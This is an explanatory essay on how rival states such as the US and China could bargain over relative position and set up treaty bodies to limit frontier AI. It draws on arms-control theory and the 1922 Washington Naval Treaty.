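# How rival states agree to limit frontier AI: bargaining over relative position and treaty consultation

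## What bargaining, treaty consultation and frontier AI are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents through a dedicated channel, but they have not agreed to any limit on what either country may build.

Rival states have accepted limits on dangerous technologies, including battleships, nuclear missiles and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have done so by bargaining over how much each side may have, and by setting up treaty bodies in which members can question each other's conduct and revise the rules. Restraint means that a state chooses not to build, test or use something it could. Restraint on frontier AI might rest on a bargain about who leads, on a standing treaty body, or on both.

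### Two routes, four tasks

In bargaining over relative position, rivals negotiate how much of a capability each may have compared with the other. They use concessions, threats and side payments (benefits from outside the subject of the talks, such as access to a market). A government may even start or keep a programme partly to trade it away, which diplomats call a bargaining chip. Consultative machinery is the standing bodies and procedures that an agreement creates so that the parties can exchange information, raise doubts about compliance and adapt the rules.

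Any agreement between rival states to limit frontier AI involves four tasks, which are often treated as one in debates about arms control. The states have to agree on terms, verify compliance by collecting and judging evidence, handle disputes when that evidence is unclear or points to a violation, and adapt the rules as the technology changes.

Suppose two neighbours, Northland and Southland, both own tunnelling machines that can dig under a border fortress. Northland has 60. Southland has 40 and has begun building ten more, largely so that it can offer to cancel them. Northland wants to keep its lead of three to two, and Southland wants equality. After some months they settle on 50 and 40. Northland scraps ten machines, Southland cancels its ten, and Northland opens its grain market to compensate Southland for the remaining gap. They reached these numbers by bargaining. Engineers could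 not have worked them out, because no technical fact makes 50 to 40 the right answer.

Each state then counts the other's machines by satellite. Satellites are one of a state's national technical means, the monitoring tools it can use without entering the other's territory. These tools work whether or not a joint commission exists. In the second year, Northland's satellites photograph six long sheds at a Southland quarry. Northland's generals want to start building again at once, but its delegates take the photographs to the joint commission instead. The Southlanders explain that the sheds hold mining drills and open two of the sheds. The delegates agree that a machine counts towards the cap only if its cutting head is more than four metres wide.

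The commission gave Southland a chance to explain itself before Northland reacted. But it had no power to open the sheds, and if Southland had refused to open them, Northland would have been back to making threats. A treaty can at least settle in advance how the parties will treat a refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the parties can presume a violation if one of them refuses to cooperate with checks, or can make the refusal itself a violation.

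In the fifth year, a new machine appears that digs three times as fast as the old ones. If both states can build it, the commission can write a rule that one new machine counts as three old ones. If only Northland can build it, the conversion rate determines which state leads, so the delegates are bargaining over relative position again, even though they are meeting within the commission. Adapting the rules is therefore consultation only if the change leaves the balance between the parties roughly where it was.

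### Cooperation between potential enemies

The modern idea of arms control dates from around 1960. In their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin saw its essential feature as a common interest that lets potential enemies cooperate over their military forces. Its aims were to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, and to cut the cost of preparing for it. Schelling's article *The Future of Arms Control* explains the reasoning through game theory. Military preparation is not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so even enemies can find arrangements that leave both better off.

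This definition does not require fewer weapons. An agreement that leaves both arsenals the same size but gives each side less reason to strike first would count as a success, and Schelling accepts in his article that armament may not fall at all. Two sides can also share an interest and remain rivals. Historians have since found that American leaders of the 1960s and 1970s also used arms control to protect their country's position in the balance of power. This fits bargaining over relative position rather well, but is hard to reconcile with two sides jointly seeking stability.

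A treaty, one of several legal forms states can use to agree on restraint, binds its parties under international law, which also governs how they may leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out the main exit rules, which come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party may leave on the terms the treaty provides or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen change of circumstances is a ground for leaving only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that a likely case for an AI treaty would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced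 AI than the members.

A political commitment, such as a joint statement by two presidents, creates no legal duty. Leaders can make one quickly, without the two-thirds vote that the US Senate must give to a treaty, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. Breaking it still damages a state's reputation. The difference between a political commitment and a treaty may be smaller than it seems, since Finke assumes that great powers would also comply with an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, with few material penalties for breaking it. A treaty more reliably adds a detailed text, a notice period before exit and, often, a commission.

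In parallel unilateral restraint, each state holds back by its own decision, without an agreed text, and watches whether the other does the same. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar Soviet steps eight days later. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, because arms control is a relationship between actors, but it accepts that one state may take a first step to prompt the other to respond. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of 19th- and 20th-century arms races that did not end in war, treats unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as separate strategies. Restraint without a text is quick to start, but doubts about the other side's restraint are hard to settle because the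 two sides have no shared definition of a violation and no meeting at which to raise one.

### Training and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training determines their values. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this a great many times. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour and skills, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success.

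Compute is the usual word for the chips, data centres and electricity that this work takes, and also for the amount of calculation they perform. A good AI chip of recent years can perform about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) therefore perform

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

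That is a little more than the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Five thousand chips would reach the same total in six months. Enforcing a cap on operations therefore requires knowing how many chips there are, how long they ran and what they ran.

Most proposals to limit frontier AI start from compute because it is the most physical part of AI development. Thousands of chips need buildings and power, while code and ideas fit on a memory stick. Baker and colleagues confine their study of verification to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which lets inspectors leave smaller projects alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better methods probably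 cannot make up for having a tenth as much.

Compute is an imperfect measure of what governments worry about. Finke points out that models would keep improving under a compute cap as data and algorithms got better. Baker and colleagues observe that a state could verify perfectly that a model used fewer than a set number of operations without learning whether the model is safe.

The way companies develop AI is also changing. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an industry estimate that pre-training's share of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. A cap written in 2024 for pre-training alone would by now miss most of the activity. Rules for AI therefore need adapting more urgently than rules for battleships did.

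### Who leads, and by how much

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. By this measure, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A seven-month gap means that the best Chinese model scores about as high as the best American model did seven months earlier.

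Other estimates from 2026 are close to this. The advice and research organisation 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months in *China's AI runs on American chips*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro level with an OpenAI model released eight months before it. The Decoder, which reported that result, noted that CAISI sees the gap widening while independent measures show it holding steady. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months.

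By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small lead in score is compatible with a lag of several months, and the figure is out of date. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on another composite index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, though that index had just changed its method. A lag of seven or eight months is a reasonable working figure for released models.

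The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers stay as close as they do partly by learning from American models, for example through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without such help, though the number is rough because the evidence on distillation is thin. This reliance on American models changes what a bargain would be about, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow too. ChinaTalk takes this as a reason to think that the United States could regulate without an agreement. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also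 argues that the gap during a slowdown matters more than the gap today.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and no one had a clear answer. This makes it harder to start bargaining over relative position, because each side has to know what position it would accept.

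### Why private firms matter

Private companies hold most of this capability because they paid for it. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by Business Today. This money lets companies buy chips and outbid universities and governments for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. China's leading developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, are also companies.

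A government that signs a naval treaty can order its own battleships scrapped, but to carry out an AI agreement it would first have to bind its country's companies, by law or licence, and then show its rival that it had done so. The United States and China would have unequal amounts of work to do. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens in China, where the group keeps changing.

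### Questions for the historical cases

The earlier agreements differ from AI, and from one another, in what they limited and who owned it. To compare them, one has to ask the same four questions of each:

1. What did the parties trade?
2. What machinery did they create?
3. What happened when one side disputed the other's compliance?
4. What ended the restraint, or preserved it?

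## What theory says about when rivals hold back

Rivals that want to limit a weapon have to agree on terms, and each then has to trust the other to keep them. In the 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists concentrated on trust, which they usually modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Players who meet only once will cheat. If they expect to keep meeting, each can threaten to stop cooperating as soon as the other cheats, and this threat may keep both cooperating.

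Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that this leaves out how the rivals reach a deal in the first place. There are almost always many possible treaties, and the parties rank them differently. In Fearon's model, the states first bargain over which deal to have, then enforce it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The bargaining is a war of attrition in which each state holds out for the version it prefers, despite the harm of having no agreement, until one gives in.

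### Why patience cuts both ways

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Fearon's. Two states can each earn 3 units a year by keeping an arms agreement. A state that cheats while the other complies earns 5 that year. If both cheat, or if they have no agreement, each earns 1. Both states value a unit next year at δ units today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient states. One unit every year for ever, starting today, is then worth 1/(1 − δ).

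Suppose that any cheating ends cooperation for good. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

States that care enough about the future will therefore keep the deal. But before they sign, they have to settle one last term, which gives whichever state wins it an extra unit a year. That term is worth 2 units in total at a discount factor of 0.5, and 10 at 0.9. While they hold out, each state loses 2 units a year, because it earns 1 instead of at least 3. At 0.5, a state that waits even one year ends up worse off, even if its rival is certain to give way then. At 0.9, it could wait three years for a certain victory and still gain overall, and at 0.99 it could wait 40.

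The same patience that makes an agreement easy to enforce thus makes it harder to reach. In Fearon's model, if the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x − y is the difference between the two deals on offer, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future, so a low r means patient states. In Fearon's example, the difference is 1, each state loses 5 per year, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 2%, the formula gives an average delay of five years.

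In the model, fast detection can make up for impatience, because a cheater gains only until the other side notices and responds. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce. In the example above, a deal that gives one state 4 and the other 2 holds only if the state receiving 2 has a discount factor of at least 0.75. Weaker states, which Fearon defines as those that lose more without an agreement, will accept worse terms.

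The result about delay is less secure than the result about enforcement, because Fearon allows the states only two possible deals. If they could propose any compromise and knew each other's limits, standard bargaining models predict that they would agree immediately. Delay can return when neither knows how long the other can hold out, because a state can then show by waiting that it is not desperate. But Fearon accepts that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for that case.

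Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. Washington and Moscow both expected to face each other for decades, which should have helped them cooperate, yet they kept building weapons. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was holding out for a better deal. One memo is weak evidence for a general theory, and Fearon calls his assessment preliminary, partly because it is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future.

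Fearon also warns against generalizing from the negotiations that did take place. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it, though they may talk for show. The first serious US–Soviet bargaining produced the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance. Historians who study negotiations will therefore find diplomats arguing mostly about terms, because states never seriously negotiated over the problems with the worst risk of cheating.

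The model also implies that the longer states expect a treaty's consultative body to last, the harder they will bargain over its founding rules, because more is at stake. Once the body exists, it can make later bargaining easier. Past settlements make some compromises obvious, rules of procedure set who proposes what and when, and a government that causes talks to break down suffers politically. Fearon thinks scholars should study treaty bodies more as places to bargain and less as aids to monitoring.

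### When power is shifting

Realists, who hold that states care above all about power and security, had a different objection to the optimistic view of cooperation. A state may refuse even a beneficial deal if its rival would gain more, because the rival could later use the difference against it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this worry about relative gains prominent in 1988.

Fearon argues that a deal fails because of a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once its power or incentives change. A rival may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise when it is strong. The threat of retaliation doesn't help, because the state that would have to retaliate will by then be the weaker one.

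The earlier payoffs can also illustrate this. Suppose a deal pays a state 3 units a year for four years but lets its rival pull so far ahead that the state gets nothing afterwards. Without a deal, it gets 1 unit a year forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 10.3 units and no deal is worth 10, so the state signs by a narrow margin. At 0.95, the deal is worth 11.1 and no deal is worth 20, so the more patient state refuses. It does so because it fears getting nothing once its rival is ahead, not because it hopes to win better terms.

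Concern about relative gains does not always rule out a deal. The parties could divide the benefits so that the balance of power stays the same, for example through unequal cuts or side payments. Fearon points out that realists have not explained when such a division would be impossible. He also finds little evidence for their view in Grieco's study of trade talks between the United States and Europe, where both sides bargained hard but showed few signs of fearing future coercion. That fear is more plausible when the talks concern a source of military power.

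Even a perfectly balanced deal can reduce arms only to a certain level. In a later model, presented in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) has two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to arm less, but only down to the point at which attacking would become worthwhile, which he calls the war constraint. Arming to deter an attack also makes peace more expensive, so each state values the status quo less and its rival needs more arms to deter it. This feedback can occur even when both states judge each other's intentions correctly.

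### How inspections can block a deal

Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that much of the discussion of arms control is about how adversaries can prove they are complying without making themselves easier to spy on. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this difficulty as the main reason states so seldom limit their arms.

In theory, two rivals should prefer to agree on the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money they would spend on racing. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they fail to agree, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. But inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance. For example, a team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

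A deal therefore needs enough monitoring that cheating would probably be detected before the cheater benefited. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible. This is another commitment problem, since the inspecting side cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

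Coe and Vaynman expect a deal without inspections (a "closed" deal) where spies and satellites are enough to catch cheating. They expect one with inspections (an "open" deal) where inspectors are necessary but would see little else of value. Otherwise they expect no deal. Only one state can arm in their model, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

Surprisingly, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each state would immediately see a breakout by the other, meaning a secret or sudden move beyond the agreed limits to gain an advantage. It could then respond as well as it could have with no deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This assumes that the deal does not slow the response, but a state that had closed its own factories under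 the treaty would start from further behind.

How much an inspection reveals depends on the weapon and the country. Small items that factories can make quickly, or that look like civilian goods, need more intrusive checks. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear bomb fuel with a ban on turning that fuel into a weapon. Fuel plants are large and few, so inspectors could watch them without seeing much else. Turning the fuel into a weapon takes little space and can look like testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors might have to visit many military bases. Inspections also weaken a country's security less if it has a free press and privately owned facilities than if the army runs the sites and the government hides much else.

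Their clearest evidence comes from Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

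Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections could have verified such limits. Britain refused inspections because they would have exposed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise of protection from Germany.

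Coe and Vaynman find the same worry throughout the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. The agreements that followed mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which shows how important the cases are but not how much spending the trade-off caused. The Iraqi tapes are strong evidence because Saddam was speaking in private to his own officials. The reasons American officials gave during the Cold War are harder to interpret. In the 1950s, and again over SALT I, a US–Soviet arms agreement of 1972, the American military objected that Soviet compliance would be too hard to check. Fearon observes that this objection was often an acceptable cover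 for disliking the terms, and he cites research showing that most American officials in the 1950s preferred a buildup anyway. But he also accepts that Soviet leaders did fear spying. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. Fear of exposure therefore seems to explain the Soviet position, while the American position seems to have come from a belief that the United States could win by waiting.

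Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors could reduce the need for inspections. More open societies could too, because their compliance is easier to watch from outside. Rivals could also use a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how that trust can fail.

### Consultation or punishment

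Once rivals have signed a treaty, they need a way to deal with suspected breaches. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove this statistically. Critics call their approach the managerial school. They argue that officials usually follow the rules because they have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of each one. Long negotiations also bring a treaty close to what its members want, and governments would hardly take such care over the wording if they did not expect it to bind them.

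In this view, few breaches are deliberate. Most come from ambiguous wording, a government's limited capacity to comply, or the time needed to make the social and economic changes a treaty requires. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and they would not fix these problems. Members do better to discuss the case, help a struggling government, or clarify the rule. A treaty body can also keep the rules up to date, for example if members let it interpret the treaty or change technical annexes by vote.

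The evidence for this is suggestive. The political scientist Robert Keohane reviewed two centuries of American foreign policy and found only 40 interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. Washington accused Moscow of many arms control violations, and Chayes and Chayes judge that all were open to genuine argument except one, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States also tested the limits of its commitments in the 1970s, when it put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work although it had agreed not to deliberately hide weapons from satellites. The two governments later settled the matter with an explicit rule.

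Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, think states' good record of complying with treaties is misleading. They imagine a school board member who concludes that orchestra rehearsals are useless because, after they were cut, the orchestra played no more wrong notes at concerts than one in a district that kept them. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States choose their treaties too, and may comply well because the treaties ask little of them. Downs and colleagues therefore focus on the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

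In one example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each violation brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Many arms agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty signed in 1979, required some cuts in missiles and bombers but would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70% by 1985, roughly as both sides had planned. Trade rules, by contrast, have become much stricter over time, and penalties have grown with them. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

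Downs and colleagues also re-examine a case that the managerial school cites as evidence for its view. From 1954 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges still ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. New rules agreed in 1978 required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. However, a missing tank is also much easier to spot than an illegal discharge. Since violations became easier to detect at the same time as punishment became stronger, the case cannot show which change raised compliance.

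The hardest cases for the enforcement school are the nuclear treaties signed around the end of the Cold War. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and START cut the long-range nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%, though neither set formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that these treaties may have demanded less than they appear to. They may be right, but nearly every ambitious treaty follows some political change, and their theory is hard to test if every such treaty can be explained away like this. Xinyuan Dai, another political scientist, draws a more useful point from their work. Parties to some US–Soviet agreements expected a dramatic breach to bring punishment even though the texts provided for none. The other side's ability to start building weapons again can itself serve as enforcement.

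Fearon raises a different difficulty for the enforcement school. If weak enforcement were all that kept states from deep and valuable agreements, their leaders should have been frustrated and looking for better ways to monitor each other, but American leaders in the 1950s mostly were not. Chayes and Chayes argue that a modest treaty may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, but reply that governments know much more about how to punish than how to change one another's preferences.

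Punishing a breach also requires a government willing to do so. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to protect the negotiating process, avoids acting on breaches, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a rival comes to expect this, a treaty with excellent inspectors may deter cheating about as poorly as a treaty with none.

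### What the cases should show

| Theory | What the historical cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon's two-stage model | Long stalemates over the terms of lasting agreements, and concessions when having no deal becomes more costly | Quick agreement on lasting limits that clearly favour one side |
| Commitment problem | Restraint that breaks down when one party expects to pull ahead or fall behind | Restraint that survives a large shift in power |
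| Coe and Vaynman's trade-off | Limits on things that rivals can count from outside, with inspections only where inspectors see few other secrets | Intrusive inspections at sites full of other secrets |
| Managerial school | Disputes about wording and capacity, which the parties settle by talking | Deliberate, hidden breaches that consultation fails to cure |
| Enforcement school | Good compliance with modest treaties, and deep cuts only where cheats expect punishment | Deep, lasting cuts with no credible threat behind them |

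The managerial and enforcement schools both expect states to comply with undemanding treaties, so compliance with those treaties doesn't show which school is right. Better tests are treaties that required a real sacrifice and under which a state later faced a serious accusation of cheating. If the accused state returned to compliance after an explanation or a clearer rule, that would support Chayes and Chayes, whereas a return only when its rival threatened to rearm or to withhold something it wanted would support Downs and colleagues.

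## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to destroy dozens of battleships, some of them half built, and to start almost no new ones for ten years. France and Italy also signed, with much lower limits. The treaty was plainly a bargain over relative position, because its main terms set how many tons of warships each country could have.

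### What each power wanted

The treaty mainly dealt with capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried a navy's heaviest guns. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, while the United States was working towards a "Navy Second to None" (Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons*, 2022).

Both governments had trouble paying for this. Naval construction was taking up to a third of Japan's national budget (Markle, 1985, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*). Two senators in the American delegation told a colleague that there was no chance Congress would fund their navy's plans. British voters were also tired of high defence spending, according to a U.S. Navy history.

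All three powers therefore had reasons to stop building but disagreed about where to stop. The US Navy's General Board wanted twice Japan's strength, because Japan would be fighting close to home. Japanese naval planners thought it essential to have 70% of America's strength. Japan also worried about American bases on islands in the western Pacific. An American intelligence summary from October 1921 concluded that keeping those islands unfortified mattered more to Tokyo than the fleet ratio.

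### The opening offer

When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, most delegates expected Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, to give a welcoming speech. Hughes instead proposed a ten-year "naval holiday" and named 66 ships for the three largest navies to scrap.

| | Ships to scrap | Tons given up | Ships left | Tons left | Ceiling in the final treaty (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
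| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 19, plus 4 planned | 583,375 | 22 | 604,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 10 | 299,700 | 315,000 |

The final ceilings stand in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy later received 175,000 tons each.

Half of the American ships on the list were new, and the United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, according to the speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The navy had ordered these ships because it wanted them, but the United States now used them as a bargaining chip.

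Hughes expected that if each country argued for a ratio based on its own needs, the demands would rise without end. He therefore proposed freezing the navies at their existing strength, or "stopping where we are", as he put it in a telegram that the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. In Fearon's terms, this gave the conference one obvious settlement instead of a long fight over several. The freeze still required a rule for counting unfinished ships, and Hughes counted them in proportion to the work done. This suited the United States, which had the most under construction. He told the ambassador that Japan's true share was nearer 50% and that 60% was generous.

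### How Japan came to accept 60%

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the plan in principle but asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. With the American ceiling at 525,000 tons, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. The higher share would have cut the American advantage from 1.67:1 to 1.43:1.

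Hughes was reading Kato's diplomatic cables. A small codebreaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley had solved Japan's diplomatic codes and sent Hughes translations throughout the conference. On 28 November Tokyo instructed its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They were to try for 70%, then 65%. If that failed, they could accept 60%, provided that Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their Pacific defences. Tokyo wanted to avoid Hughes's original terms if possible. Yardley's office had decoded the message by 2 December.

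The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* treats this telegram as more or less decisive, since Hughes now had only to keep pressing. Markle is more sceptical, and the dates support him. Hughes had called 60% essential in November, before Tokyo sent the telegram, and by 23 November the American ambassador in Tokyo had independently advised against large concessions. The decoded messages probably made it easier for Hughes to hold his position, and they gave him a good idea of how long Japan would hold out. The three powers settled the ratio within five weeks.

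Kato also had a poor alternative to an agreement. On 1 December he warned Tokyo that if the conference collapsed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than 60%. The next day he told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that conceding the ratio would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people", and asked for help justifying it at home. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from 1936, quotes the minutes, in which Kato suggested that the United States stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified in return.

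Hughes agreed to most of this as part of a wider Pacific settlement. Under Article XIX of the treaty, the United States could not build new bases or fortifications in Guam, the Philippines or the Aleutians. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

Hughes gave up little with this concession because he believed that Congress would refuse to pay for major Pacific bases in peacetime, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* points out. It mattered far more to Japan. An American fleet without nearby bases would have struggled to use its full strength in Japanese waters, so distance made up for part of the tonnage Japan had given up. Kato told Tokyo that the freeze was very advantageous to national defence.

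Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as unfinished, although it had already steamed 500 miles. To restore the ratio, the United States completed two more modern battleships and Britain built two new ones, and both scrapped older ships in exchange. In the end Japan got roughly the third option in its instructions, which was better than Hughes's opening offer.

### Rules without a commission

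The treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. Each country had to make a condemned ship useless for war within six months, for example by removing all its guns and ammunition, and finish scrapping it within 18 months. It also had to tell the others when it authorised, started and completed a replacement, and report the new ship's dimensions.

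The five powers appointed no inspectors and created no commission to interpret the rules or hear complaints. They could manage without inspectors because, as Coe and Vaynman observe, spies could count large warships in the shipyards. Instead of a commission, they relied on occasional conferences. A country could ask for one if changed circumstances affected its naval security, and the United States had to call one after eight years to consider new technology. Finke writes that several parties later violated the treaty, either in spirit or outright. A government that suspected a rival of building overweight cruisers could only protest through its embassy or try to bring all five powers together.

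The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936. Any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice, without having to state a reason. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all of them.

### Cruisers, London and the end of the limits

Hughes had also proposed ceilings for smaller warships: 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain, 270,000 for Japan, and separate totals for submarines. The final treaty dropped these ceilings and let each navy have any number of cruisers, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Navies soon treated the maximum as a target, and competition shifted to large cruisers. Britain had particular reason to want many cruisers because they protected its sea routes. The Spectator (1921) reported that Balfour had reminded the conference that the British Empire depended entirely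 on those routes.

The negotiators also raised Hughes's proposed limit on total aircraft carrier tonnage from 80,000 to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. Hughes had not tried to limit naval aircraft, since commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for naval use.

A conference on smaller warships failed at Geneva in 1927, but another succeeded at London in 1930. In the London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the main naval powers agreed to start no replacement capital ships until the end of 1936, apart from a few that France and Italy were still entitled to build. The three largest navies also agreed to scrap more old ones. The London conference also showed a drawback of fixed ratios. Each new category of ship needs its own ratio, so each extension reopens the argument about rank. Japan again asked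 for 70% but accepted 60% in heavy cruisers and about 70% in smaller warships taken together, as the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* explains.

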